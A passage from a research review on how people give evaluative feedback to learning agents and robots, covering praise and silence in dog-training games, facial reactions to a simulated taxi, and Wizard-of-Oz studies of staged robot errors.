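Even the drop between the two versions is uncertain. The averages differ by 0.48 with a standard error of about 0.26, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. The fading of praise within each version is much clearer, but it doesn't show what praise means. MacGlashan and colleagues' advantage reading predicts that praise for a step will fall to zero once the dog always takes it, while praise as a fixed label for correctness should not fall at all. Praise fell only part of the way to zero. People may send a message less strongly once they think the dog has understood it, or they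 may get bored.

### Learning algorithms in place of the script

In their third set of experiments, Ho and colleagues replaced the scripted agents with algorithms that learned live. They assigned 180 people to six algorithms, and repeated the experiment twice with 180 new people each time. Four algorithms maximized reward, two by learning through trial and error and two by planning ahead with a map of the grid. Within each pair, one started with neutral expectations and the other with optimistic ones, which led it to explore more. The other two inferred the target, with different assumptions about which targets were likely.

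Training lasted ten game days of up to ten steps each. The researchers first ran simulated teachers to make sure the task was possible in that time. A teacher who gave a large reward only at the house, like the one in the right-hand column of the table, successfully trained all six algorithms. A teacher who marked each step as right or wrong succeeded mainly with the inferring algorithms.

Real participants got results much like those of the simulated teacher who marked each step. In the first round, the dogs stayed on the path about equally often under every algorithm during the last four days. But the reward-maximizing dogs often walked back and forth to collect more praise instead of entering the house. The inferring dogs were more likely to complete the task, and their lead grew over time. The same pattern appeared in the second round, when the dogs never took random exploratory steps,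 and in the third, when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

Ho and colleagues also found that the learners best able to maximize reward tended to be the hardest to teach. In the first round, people had less success teaching the algorithms that planned ahead than those that learned by trial and error. The trial-and-error learners sometimes kept collecting a reward they had already found and never discovered the loop that yielded more.

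These experiments fill the main gap left by the script, because participants saw dogs exploit their praise. They did not respond by praising less. In the first round, average praise for intermediate steps was nearly the same for reward-maximizing and inferring dogs. Algorithms that planned ahead even received slightly more praise than those that learned by trial and error. The comparison between groups is informative even with live learners, because the researchers assigned the algorithms.

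It is less clear that participants meant their persistent praise as a message. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive loops by mistake, so participants could have intended the praise as an incentive and designed it badly. They had at most 100 steps to work out why the dog kept turning back, and the instructions did not suggest that it might be collecting praise.

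An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling half the participants how the learner uses feedback. If the informed participants stopped praising intermediate steps, the original participants probably hadn't understood what was going wrong. If the informed participants carried on, the habit of marking correct steps must be hard to override. Either way, feedback from untrained people works better when the learning system treats it as evidence about the target.

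### Correct steps and permitted places

Only some participants in the first experiment were marking correct steps. Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants by the similarity of their feedback and found two large groups. Fifteen people rewarded steps that brought the dog closer to completing the task and punished the others. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction, and punished steps into the garden. The other eight fell into smaller groups. The 2015 paper, which used a different measure of similarity, puts 17 people in each large group and five in the rest. It identifies only one participant whose feedback would have suited a reward-maximizing dog.

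Teachers who reward permitted places create an even simpler loop, in which the dog can pace between two path tiles and earn praise for every step. These teachers' feedback also misleads a learner that takes praise to mean "this step was correct", because steps in both directions along the path earn it. Most of them had understood the task, since 11 of the 16 mentioned getting to the house when they described the goal beforehand.

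Ho and colleagues suggest that some participants may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before teaching the whole route, or may have expected the dog to recognize types of tile. The design could also have encouraged this approach, because each dog took one step and disappeared, so participants never saw a journey end in the wrong place. In either case, the view that praise is a message has to allow that one person may mean "that was the right move" while another means "you are allowed to be here".

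Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, tested whether the message also depends on what the teacher thinks the learner has understood. They asked 243 people to help a partner find one valuable object among 64 that varied in six features, including shape, color and pattern. The partner was a scripted learner, and participants could respond to its choices only on a five-point scale from "very bad" (−2) to "very good" (2).

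In the first three rounds, all partners chose an object that matched none of the target's features, then one that matched its shape, then one that matched its shape and color. In the fourth round, every partner chose an object with exactly two correct features, but the two features differed between partners.

| Features matched in round four | Mean feedback |
|---|---|
| Shape, correct in the two previous rounds, and pattern | −0.27 |
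| Color, correct in the previous round, and pattern | −0.93 |
| Tone and pattern, both new | −1.32 |

All these objects were wrong, equally far from the target and worth the same number of points. If feedback reflected only correctness, distance or points, the three averages should have been about equal. Sarin and Cushman conclude that teachers first try to establish common ground, so they respond more harshly when a learner drops features that the two had already agreed on.

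However, the partners always kept or dropped the same features, and an object with the right shape may look more like the target than one with the right tone. Sarin and Cushman acknowledge that shape and color may stand out more. Repeating the experiment with tone as the first feature and shape as a new one would show whether the learner's history or the object's appearance matters more.

### What silence means

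Ho and colleagues' participants had to respond to every step, so "do nothing" was a deliberate choice. Outside such experiments, trainers often don't respond at all. The inferring learner described above treats feedback of zero as uninformative, but Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Something from Nothing*, argue that silence can be as informative as praise or punishment. Silence means disapproval from a trainer who rewards correct actions and ignores errors, but approval from one who punishes errors and ignores correct actions.

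Their model has three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems correct with probability μ₊, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ₋. The probability of silence is then

- (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ after a correct action,
- εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ after a wrong action.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the trainer mostly gives rewards, with μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9. Silence then follows 14 percent of correct actions and 86 percent of wrong ones, so a single silence multiplies the odds that the action was wrong by about six. The numbers are reversed for a trainer who mostly punishes, and silence carries no information if μ₊ and μ₋ are equal.

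Loftin and colleagues estimated these habits in a simple game. An object approached from one edge of the screen every two seconds, and the trainer had to teach an agent in the center to run toward it. The trainer could reward the agent, punish it or do nothing. Some trainers were volunteers, many from online dog-training communities, and others came from Mechanical Turk. The table counts training sessions, and some people completed more than one. A trainer counted as responding to correct actions or to errors if they did so more than half the time.

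| Trainers and agent | Respond to both | Mostly reward correct actions | Mostly punish errors | Rarely respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, dog | 93 | 125 | 6 | 3 |
| Mechanical Turk, dog | 151 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Mechanical Turk, robot | 188 | 21 | 0 | 4 |
| Mechanical Turk, snake | 64 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Mechanical Turk, arrow | 43 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Volunteers often used silence to mean disapproval, but Mechanical Turk workers did so much less. Few people in any group used it to mean approval. Experience probably explains some of the difference, because in the first volunteer study people who had trained more dogs were more likely to reward correct actions and ignore errors. The agent's appearance had no clear effect.

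Interpreting a trainer's silence accurately can make learning significantly faster, according to *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, 2014). A longer paper, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), measured the effect with simulated trainers who mostly gave rewards. An algorithm that knew this identified the target behavior after an average of 65 steps. One that had to infer the trainer's habits needed 69, and one that ignored silence needed 153. An algorithm that took silence for approval failed in most runs. These trainers followed the model exactly, so the results show how much misreading silence can hurt learning, but not how often real trainers would cause that error.

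Loftin and colleagues used live learners in all their studies with people, both with volunteers and on Mechanical Turk. In the second volunteer study, the algorithm that inferred the trainer's habits learned the whole task in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for one that ignored silence. This is good evidence that the model is useful, but live learners are less suitable for measuring trainers' habits. An agent that learned quickly made few errors, so its trainer had few chances to show how they responded to errors.

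Some trainers also changed their habits as the agent improved. One let mistakes pass at first because the dog was new to the task, then began punishing them once it had "learned" the correct action. After that, the trainer's silence was more likely to mean approval. With a live learner, this change could depend on the agent's progress or on the time spent training. A scripted agent would separate these two explanations if it made the same errors early and late, but improved rapidly for some trainers and not at all for others.

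## Facial reactions of viewers paid by the agent's results

Trainers in the experiments so far chose what feedback to send, including none. But people also frown or smile at a machine without meaning to tell it anything. Cui and colleagues tested whether such reactions contain enough information to work out the rewards in a task. They recorded the faces of 17 people, mostly computer science students, as they watched a simulated taxi earn and lose money for them.

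### A taxi with the viewer's money

The taxi drove around an eight-by-eight grid that held up to two passengers, two roadblocks and two parked cars. It gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Each point was worth a dollar to the viewer. Participants first practiced driving the taxi themselves. They then received $12 in poker chips, spent $4 to lease a taxi for each of three trips, and gained or lost chips after each trip according to the taxi's score. At the end, they exchanged their chips for a gift card.

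Nothing the viewer did affected the driving. After each pickup or crash, the taxi chose one of the three kinds of object at random and headed for it. At every step, it also had a 10 percent chance of choosing again, because the researchers suspected that sudden changes of course would provoke stronger reactions. The three rewards add up to zero, so a taxi that hit each kind of object equally often would break even. Viewers picked their vehicle from a menu. The choice changed only the vehicle's appearance, but the researchers hoped it would make people care more about the result.

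Researchers tied viewers' pay to the agent's results so that they could label the viewers' facial reactions. To train a program to read faces, they need to know what each event was worth to the person reacting to it. A viewer with nothing at stake might enjoy the crashes. If a crash costs the viewer $5, researchers can label each reaction from the record of the trip, without having to judge what the face means.

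Cui and colleagues told participants that their reactions were being recorded for research, but not how the recordings would be used. Viewers who thought the taxi was learning from their faces might have tried to teach it, and a smile meant as praise is evaluative feedback. The instruction removed the reason to teach, but participants still knew that someone wanted to see their reactions, and some may have reacted more strongly as a result. The exit survey covered participants' backgrounds but not what they thought the recordings were for.

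### Six people try to read the faces

Before training a program, six of the researchers tried the task themselves. Each watched one shortened trip from every participant, with that participant's face shown next to a version of the game in which colored masks hid what the objects were. They then ranked the three kinds of object by reward.

Cui and colleagues scored these rankings with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings one pair at a time. Three objects make three pairs, so

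τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / 3.

| Guessed ranking, best to worst | Pairs in the right order | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger, roadblock, parked car (correct) | 3 | 1 |
| Passenger, parked car, roadblock | 2 | 1/3 |
| Roadblock, passenger, parked car | 2 | 1/3 |
| Roadblock, parked car, passenger | 1 | −1/3 |
| Parked car, passenger, roadblock | 1 | −1/3 |
| Parked car, roadblock, passenger | 0 | −1 |

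Random guessing gives an average of zero. Five of the six judges averaged more than that, but only the best, at 0.57, was significantly above chance after a correction for multiple tests. The sixth averaged −0.18, and the mean for all six was 0.21. The best judge put about 78 percent of pairs in the right order, and the group about 60 percent. The reactions therefore contain some information, but most of the judges could extract little of it, even though they had designed the experiment.

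Two of the researchers also marked every smile, pout, raised eyebrow, frown, nod, head shake and eye-roll in the videos, without seeing the game. Smiles were common but had no strong link to good or bad events. Frowns tended to follow losses and nods gains, typically by about a second and a half. Reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 looked similar.

### From a face to a ranking

The program first used existing software to measure facial muscle movements and head motion in each frame of video. A neural network then took a short window of these measurements, starting at the event, and gave a probability for each of the three rewards. The network received no information about the game, so in principle the researchers could use it with other tasks. During training, it also predicted the gestures that the researchers had marked, which helped it learn from so few people.

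The second stage combined the network's guesses over a whole trip. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three kinds of object. If m is one of these assignments, its probability after a series of events is

P(m | reactions) ∝ P(m) × Π_i p_i(m),

where p_i(m) is the probability that the network gives, after event i, to the reward that m assigns to the object involved.

For example, suppose all six assignments start out equally likely. The taxi hits object A, and the network gives probabilities of 0.5 to +6, 0.3 to −1 and 0.2 to −5. The taxi then hits object B, and the network gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, in the same order. The assignment in which A is worth +6 and B is worth −5 gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the assignment with those two rewards swapped gets 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. After two events, the first assignment's probability has risen from 17 to 35 percent. Weak evidence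 can therefore add up over a trip. Errors can also add up, because the formula treats each reaction as independent. A viewer who keeps smiling about something unrelated may raise the estimated value of whatever the taxi hits in the meantime.

Cui and colleagues set aside one of each viewer's three trips and trained the network on the other two. On the trips set aside, the program's rankings were significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024, or p = 0.02 without the gesture training). Because the network had trained on the same 17 faces, this result doesn't show that it could interpret a new viewer's face. When the researchers tested the program on the trips that the human judges had seen, it did poorly on mostly the same viewers as the judges did, perhaps because some people's faces show little of their reactions.

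The researchers also trained networks to predict the advantage of each action, whether the action was optimal, and several related quantities. None did better than always guessing the average. This is only weak evidence that the reactions reflect reward rather than advantage, the interpretation MacGlashan and colleagues proposed for deliberate feedback. Pickups and crashes are usually several steps apart, while the advantage can change at every step, faster than a face does. Cui and colleagues suspect that this mismatch hindered the networks.

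### New viewers, then a new robot

In the next test, the taxi used the reactions as it drove, updating the probabilities of the six reward assignments and following a nearly optimal route for the most likely one. Ten new people each watched one trip. In nine trips, the taxi earned more than it would have by driving at random. In seven, the most likely assignment at the end was one that leads to optimal driving. Two of the six assignments put passengers first. If both count as leading to optimal driving, guessing would produce seven or more such trips only about 2 percent of the time.

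The conditions were much less controlled than in the original experiment. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers ran these sessions at home with their friends, who received no pay and did not practice driving first. Cui and colleagues suspect that this made the results worse. Using friends could also have improved them, since a friend might guess what the taxi was learning from and help it. The taxi also now learned during the session, so each viewer saw different driving.

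In the last test, 14 of the original 17 viewers watched a real robot arm do a different task, sorting objects on a table. They earned $2 when it put a can in the recycling bin and lost $1 when it put in anything else. The researchers had programmed eight short routines in advance, and each viewer saw seven. This time, the network only estimated how positive each reaction was, and the researchers averaged its estimates over each routine and over all the viewers.

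The resulting ranking of the eight routines correlated with the ranking by earnings (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). This is a good result for a network trained on a taxi game, but it rests on only eight routines. These had three possible outcomes, so at least 7 of the 28 pairs were ties with no right order. Averaging over viewers also smooths out individual quirks, which a robot with a single owner could not do. The robot test used a new task, but its viewers' faces were in the training data. The live test used new people but kept the old task, so neither test shows that the network can handle new people and a new task together.

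### Money or common sense

The original experiment had no unpaid group, so it can't show how much the payment affected viewers' reactions. The taxi's rewards also matched common sense, since most people would rather see a taxi pick up passengers than hit parked cars, even with no money at stake. The good results with unpaid friends are consistent with this. A clearer test would show two groups the same trips and reverse the payments for one of them. If people who earned money from crashes nodded at crashes and frowned at pickups, their reactions would depend on the payment.

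Even with payment, viewers' faces showed the direction of a reward better than its size. In simulations based on the recorded reactions, Cui and colleagues started the program with various mistaken beliefs. The hardest to correct was a strong belief in the ranking that put passengers first but swapped the two penalties. A taxi with this belief would hit a parked car to avoid a roadblock, at a cost of $4. Viewers gained or lost chips only after the trip, which may have made small and large losses feel more alike while they watched.

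### Faces that people pose

Earlier studies asked people to teach with their faces. In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) had one well-trained user show pleasure or displeasure as a simulated gripper chose how to grasp objects. The user was to be as expressive as possible, with simple expressions that were easy to repeat. Over 15 rounds, the program needed an average of 137 corrective button presses, compared with 624 for a program without access to the user's face. The program with access learned to keep switching grips until the user made a "go ahead" expression. This is useful, but the user was signaling deliberately with their face, much as they would with a button.

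Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of telling people that an agent learns from their facial expressions. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors trained a video game character, Mario, by pressing keys for reward and punishment. The researchers told about half of them that their facial expressions would also train Mario, although only the key presses did. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard with the scores of family or friends who were training their own Marios in the same room. The researchers then used a neural network to predict from two seconds of video whether a key press was positive or negative, and tested it only on people whose faces were not in its training data.

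| Accuracy of the network | No leaderboard | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Key presses only | 66% | 73% |
| Told to use their faces as well | 70% | 78% |

Guessing would be right about half the time. The instruction added four or five percentage points to accuracy, and the visitors who received it moved their faces more, which Li and colleagues attribute to exaggeration. This supports Cui and colleagues' decision to say little about the recordings. The leaderboard added seven or eight points, so having something at stake may make faces easier to read even without such an instruction. That fits the reasoning behind paying viewers, though competing with a sibling is different from watching a taxi earn money.

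The two studies also labeled the faces differently. Li and colleagues compared each face with the same person's key press. If a trainer mistook a good jump for a bad one, frowned and pressed the punishment key, a prediction of punishment counted as correct. In the taxi experiment, the label came from the game, so a viewer's mistake counted against the network. The museum results therefore show that faces match people's stated judgments, while the taxi results show that faces carry some information about the agent's actual performance. Everyone at the museum was also deliberately teaching, including those who had been told nothing about faces.

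Posing also changes what a smile means. Li and colleagues told visitors that happy expressions would count as reward, so a smile was a reasonable sign of approval. In the taxi experiment, which had no such rule, smiles were a weak sign of approval. A system trained on posed faces could easily mistake a viewer's laugh at a crash for approval.

### Fading reactions and busy people

Later evidence suggests that people's reactions change with experience, which Cui and colleagues did not model. In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) recorded 72 people playing six games of Space Invaders with a robot teammate. The robot stayed on its own side of the screen in the first two games, came over to help three times in each of the next two, and helped once in each of the last two. People's faces moved more during every visit in the third and fourth games than during those in the fifth and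 sixth. They also moved more during the first visit of the third game than during the last visit of the fourth.

The robot's late visits came only after it had destroyed all the enemies on its own side, so they may have seemed less generous as well as less new. In a second experiment, a robot photographer took pictures of 40 people, and their expressions also faded over the session, but only slightly. Both measures add up all facial movement, so they show that reactions weakened but not whether people were less pleased. A program that ignores history could still misclassify a viewer who has got used to crashes as one who doesn't mind them.

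The taxi's viewers also had nothing else to look at. *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2023) studied people who were moving around, with sixty participants in virtual reality headsets following a robot through a crowded warehouse. The robot switched between leading them efficiently, spinning on the spot and going the wrong way. The simulation paused around each change so that participants could rate the robot, and everyone received $15 however well the robot did.

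Zhang and colleagues found that facial expressions alone helped to predict the ratings, but that the positions of the robot, the person and their surroundings were critical to the predictions. Someone who looks down may be watching the robot or avoiding an obstacle. A network given only faces is easier to move to a new task, as Cui and colleagues intended, but it can't distinguish these cases. The predictions again separated good from bad better than they matched exact ratings, although choosing between two options is easier than choosing among five.

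When people work alongside a robot, their own actions are another source of information about what they want. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, had participants assemble pizzas with a robot and give it feedback by pressing buttons. Their program used both the feedback and the participants' actions to estimate their preferences. Adding the actions improved the estimates in simulations, and the researchers saw a similar trend with real participants. The method doesn't need anyone to watch the robot or react to it, but it assumes that people's actions roughly follow their preferences.

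Reading strangers' faces across many different scenes remains difficult. In *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) supplied competitors with webcam videos of 45 people watching 46 fixed clips, 40 of which showed a robot or a person failing. The organizers trained a network on 36 of the viewers and tested it on the other nine. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to clips with and without failures, was 50.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the organizers' network on at least one task.

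The low score makes the taxi results look more dependent on their setting, in which attentive viewers had practiced one simple game and saw the same three events repeatedly. It doesn't show that faces are uninformative without payment, because the clips varied far more than the taxi game did and the network had few clips without a failure to learn from.

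## Robots that fail on cue, often with a hidden operator

The taxi's viewers could only watch it crash, but in other experiments people were working with a robot, talking to it or, as they believed, teaching it when it failed. Because the researchers choose the mistake in advance, they know when to look for a reaction. Many of these experiments are Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden person operates the robot.

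### How a Wizard-of-Oz session works

Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*, analyzed recordings of their own study, in which 21 people gave spoken commands to a robot vacuum cleaner. One researcher stood with the participant and told them that the robot was voice-controlled and that there was no wrong way to instruct it. A second researcher, posing as an observer, sat in the same room and operated the robot from a laptop. This researcher listened to each command, started a suitable movement and sent a spoken reply through the robot.

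Both researchers followed a written protocol that limited what the operator could do. In one of the five scenarios, the operator started the robot cleaning and the participant had to interrupt it. When the participant gave the instruction, the operator stopped the robot and sent it back to its base, even if the participant had asked it to clean somewhere else next. The study was meant to find out how people would phrase commands, so the protocol could not list them all, and the operator also had to improvise. A spare robot was available in case the first one broke down.

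Researchers planning such a study have to decide what the operator can see, hear and do, how quickly the operator should respond, and what participants will believe. The vacuum cleaner's operator could hear everything in the room, including hesitations that a speech-recognition program might have missed.

The method comes from research on talking to computers in ordinary language, done before any program could understand it well enough. *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud* (Pettersson and Wik, 2014) traces similar experiments back to 1971. J. F. Kelley named the method in the early 1980s, after the man who hides behind a screen in *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. Kelley was developing a calendar program, and in the first tests a person did its language processing.

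At about the same time, Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz tested a "listening typewriter" to find out how much imperfection users would tolerate. A hidden typist typed what participants dictated, and the system replaced every word outside a fixed dictionary with a row of Xs. The machine already failed on cue, because the dictionary rather than the typist determined its errors.

Riek (2012), in *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, reviewed 54 robot experiments published from 2001 to 2011. Operators most often handled the robot's side of a conversation. About 91 percent of the experiments limited what the operator could make the robot do, but only 11 percent limited what the operator could perceive. Two of the 54 reported measuring the operator's errors, and about 5 percent reported training the operator beforehand. Other researchers may have done these things without reporting them, but readers of their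 papers can't tell how consistently the robot behaved.

Riek therefore proposed a list of questions that every report should answer, including how many operators took part, who they were, how much training they had, whether they knew the hypothesis and how the researchers dealt with operators' mistakes. Others cover what the researchers told participants and whether the simulation convinced them.

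### A robot arm drops a box

Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, staged a single mistake and recorded the faces of 23 people who saw it. Participants thought they were programming a robot arm to unpack groceries. After an error-free practice task to get used to the moving arm, they guided it by hand through picking up a box of pasta and placing it on a table. The arm placed this box correctly, then dropped a second one. The researchers had programmed every movement in advance, and an experimenter in another room started each one at the right moment.

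All 23 participants said afterward that they had seen an error, and on average they rated its severity at 4.9 out of 7. Two of them had shown no visible reaction, and two others had reacted even when the arm simply picked something up. On average, a reaction began half a second after the error became clear and lasted almost 12 seconds.

The researchers measured 17 facial muscle movements three times a second. Sixteen differed in intensity between reactions to the error and the rest of the session, all except the lowering of the brow, the main movement in a frown. Some of the 16 differences may not be reliable, because the statistical test treated each measurement as independent, although successive measurements of one face are closely related. Still, a reaction without a clear frown fits surprise or amusement at least as well as disapproval.

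A small neural network then classified each moment as "error" or "no error". Let w_t be the network's confidence if it chose "error" at moment t, and zero otherwise. The program announced an error when

w_t + w_{t−1} + … + w_{t−10} ≥ 6,

a sum over 11 moments, or about 3.7 seconds. At full confidence, six moments (two seconds) are enough. At a confidence of 0.8, the program needs eight. This rule filters out twitches, but at the cost of a delay.

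Stiber and colleagues trained the network on the 19 people with ordinary reactions, leaving one out each time for testing. It detected every drop, typically about three seconds late, with 0.61 false alarms per trial. It failed on the four people they had excluded, missing the error for the two who did not react and raising two false alarms for each of the two who reacted to everything.

A stricter test used five new people, who thought they were teaching the arm to sort pipes and joints into bins. Each saw three errors in random order: a physical one, such as dropping an object; a conceptual one, such as choosing the wrong bin; and a failure to generalize, such as missing an object because the gripper was at the wrong angle. The published rates imply that the program detected 11 of the 15 errors and raised six false alarms. Judging roughly from the length of the recordings, the same number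 of alarms (17) at random times would have caught only about one error in seven. What the program had learned therefore carried over to new people and mostly new kinds of error, though five people are too few to show how well it would work in general.

The errors in this test came about every minute and a half. At the same false alarm rate, a robot that rarely fails would raise about 15 false alarms an hour, many more than its correct ones. The real rate might be lower, since some of the false alarms in the test were aftereffects of the planned errors.

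All the false alarms in the two studies came from reactions to other things the arm did. Some people reacted when the arm placed an object correctly, and some showed relief when it worked again after a mistake. If a robot treated every strong reaction as disapproval, it would learn to avoid the correct move that had just relieved its user. In terms of the advantage, Q − V, the program seems to respond to the size of the difference between what the arm did and what the person expected, but not to its sign.

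Participants thought they had programmed the arm, so they may also have been reacting to their own performance. They blamed themselves little, averaging 2 and 3 out of 7 in the two studies, but some of the wincing could have been embarrassment.

The planned time of an error did not always match when people noticed it. Reactions to conceptual errors began on average 0.7 seconds before two people coding the videos were certain something was going wrong. Participants could presumably see the arm heading for the wrong bin. An experimenter who looked for reactions only after the object landed would miss their start.

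### Awkward moments and ignored mistakes

A robot's mistakes in conversation are harder to notice than a dropped box. The ERR@HRI challenges, a series of competitions to detect robot errors from people's behavior, began with conversational mistakes that nobody had planned. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) supplied measurements of the faces, voices and posture of 23 employees who had talked to a robot well-being coach at work over four weeks. Two people watched almost 700 minutes of video and separately marked when the robot made a mistake, such as interrupting or not answering, and when the employee looked awkward, meaning confused, uncertain, distressed or uncomfortable.

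The published totals show how often the two coincided. The robot was making a mistake for 6,719 seconds, the employee looked awkward for 7,057, and at least one of these was true for 11,417. The overlap is therefore

6,719 + 7,057 − 11,417 = 2,359 seconds.

Employees looked awkward during 35 percent of the time when the robot was making a mistake and 14 percent of the rest. Awkwardness is therefore some evidence of a mistake, but a program that recognized awkwardness perfectly would still miss about two-thirds of the time marked as mistakes, and two-thirds of its detections would fall at times when the robot was doing nothing wrong. These figures may understate the connection, because a reaction can start after a short mistake has ended, or overstate it, because anyone who has just watched a robot interrupt someone may be more inclined to see discomfort.

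The next challenge, *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025), used about 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. The errors were again spontaneous. Coders found 414 occasions when the system departed from its designed behavior, and 224 when a user tried to interrupt or correct it. Users can also object to a system that is working as designed, so the second count doesn't measure how many errors they noticed. But Cao and colleagues note that users did not react to every error.

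People corrected the social robot far more often than the voice assistant. In discussions of a policy question, the social robot made 85 errors and people corrected it 82 times, while the voice assistant made 88 errors and people corrected it only 27 times. People may find it easier to interrupt a robot with a face. However, the conversations came from different studies, and the social robot study was about how robots should handle interruptions, so its design may have encouraged people to interrupt.

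The most recent challenge went back to using fixed videos. Besides the clips of failures described earlier, Parreira and colleagues used 30 videos that stopped just before the outcome. Twenty-nine viewers predicted whether each situation would end well or badly while a webcam recorded their faces. The label was the viewer's prediction, regardless of the actual outcome, so this task tested whether viewers' faces show what they expect.

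The table compares results for people whose data the programs had not trained on. AUC is the probability that a program scores a randomly chosen positive example, such as a stretch with an error, higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Task | New people | Measure | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned errors in sorting (Stiber and colleagues) | 5 | Errors detected | 73% | about 15% |
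| Coach's mistakes (Spitale and colleagues) | 5 | Balanced accuracy | 54% | 50% |
| Coach's users looking awkward (Spitale and colleagues) | 5 | Balanced accuracy | 57% | 50% |
| System errors in conversation (Cao and colleagues) | 5 | AUC | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Users' attempts at correction (Cao and colleagues) | 5 | AUC | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Viewers' predictions (Parreira and colleagues) | 6 | AUC | 0.56 | 0.50 |

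The programs in every row but the first are baselines that the organizers supplied for competitors to beat, and in each challenge some competitors did. The baselines still give an idea of how difficult the tasks are. The program for detecting the coach's mistakes was right 71 percent of the time, while always answering "no mistake" would have been right 83 percent of the time.

The program for detecting errors in conversation found about 40 percent of them but also raised 163 false alarms. Its overall score implies that only about one alarm in six was correct. That estimate may be slightly high, because Cao and colleagues adjusted the program's threshold after seeing its results on the test data.

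The better result with the robot arm is probably due largely to its script. The person was watching the arm closely and had little reason to speak, and the failure was visible. In a conversation, talking moves a person's face, and an inappropriate reply may only become apparent a sentence later. Users' attempts at correction were easier to detect than the errors themselves, probably because the program could also use their speech. But these attempts are mostly deliberate, so they provide less evidence of what people reveal without meaning to.

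### Reactions and ratings from the same person

Detecting that something went wrong is not enough to tell what the person thought of it. The two REACT datasets, which Candon and colleagues used to show that expressions fade with time, can help because they pair reactions with explicit judgments. In one, people played Space Invaders with a robot teammate and gave it feedback by keyboard. The researchers told them this would help the robot learn, but its strategy actually changed on a fixed schedule. In the other, people rated the actions of a robot photographer as it took their pictures.

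A researcher could therefore check whether a smile went with a good rating or a bad one. Candon and colleagues did not do this in their own analysis, and they did not report how accurately the ratings could be predicted.

The robot photographer also shows that a reaction can have many meanings. Before each picture, it performed four actions, which could include telling a joke, asking the person to smile or turning its face away. People's faces tended to move more as the picture approached, though their expressions faded over the session. Some of that movement was probably amusement, some was obedience and some may have been preparation for the photograph, none of which is the same as approval of the robot's last action.

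The Space Invaders teammate has a different limitation, which is that its failure doesn't happen at a single moment. At its worst, it stayed on its own side of the screen when it could have helped. The script specifies this behavior exactly, but there is no obvious point at which to look for a reaction.

Explicit reports can fill some of these gaps. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) describes a robot arm whose software looks for signs of an error in the user's face and speech, but also lets the user report one aloud. Either one can start the same repair process. Spoken reports would help with people like the two who saw the box fall without visibly reacting, as long as they spoke up.

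### The operator's own mistakes

When a person operates the robot, some of its failures may be accidents. *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Torubarova, Miniota and Pereira, 2026) measured how much the operator's equipment matters. Five new operators, each with an hour of practice, ran a robotic head that discussed ethical dilemmas with 25 people. Every participant had three five-minute conversations with the same operator but believed that each conversation used a different computer system.

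In the first condition, operators saw video and an automatic transcript of the participant's speech. They answered mainly by pressing buttons for prewritten lines, which the robot spoke in a synthetic voice. The second condition used the same controls, but operators could also hear the participant. In the third, operators wore a virtual reality headset and spoke freely in their own voices, while the robot copied their facial expressions.

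| | Video and transcript | Video and live sound | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pause before the robot replied | 6.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.3 s |
| Changes of speaker in which the robot interrupted | 18% | 14% | 6% |
| Participants' rating of its intelligence (1–5) | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Participants' rating of its likeability (1–5) | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Operators' rating of usability (0–100) | 38 | 62 | 43 |

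In the first two columns, which matter most for scripted experiments, the robot spoke prewritten lines in a synthetic voice. Participants still found it more intelligent and more likeable when its operator could hear them. The researchers changed the robot's face, voice and topic between conversations in random order, so these changes should not favor either condition. Interruptions did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so the shorter pauses are the more likely reason for the higher ratings.

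Cao and colleagues counted interruptions and failures to respond as robot errors. An experimenter who plans one wrong answer per conversation may therefore produce several unplanned errors as well, and participants' faces and ratings will reflect all of them. If the pauses are equally long in every condition, they mostly add noise. But if the operator takes longer to find the button for a wrong answer than for a right one, people may seem to disapprove of the mistake when they are annoyed by the wait.

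Delay can also change what people do. Pettersson and Wik describe an experiment by Robins and colleagues in which children beat a rhythm on a tambourine for a robot to repeat. When the robot also made facial expressions and gestures, children drummed for longer if it was slow to answer.

Giving operators better information is the obvious remedy, but it makes the simulated robot less realistic. An operator who hears every word can respond to a sigh or a change of tone that the planned robot could not detect. Letting operators speak freely also means researchers lose control of the wording, and it can reveal that a person is controlling the robot. In the headset condition, 42 percent of participants suggested this when asked afterward.

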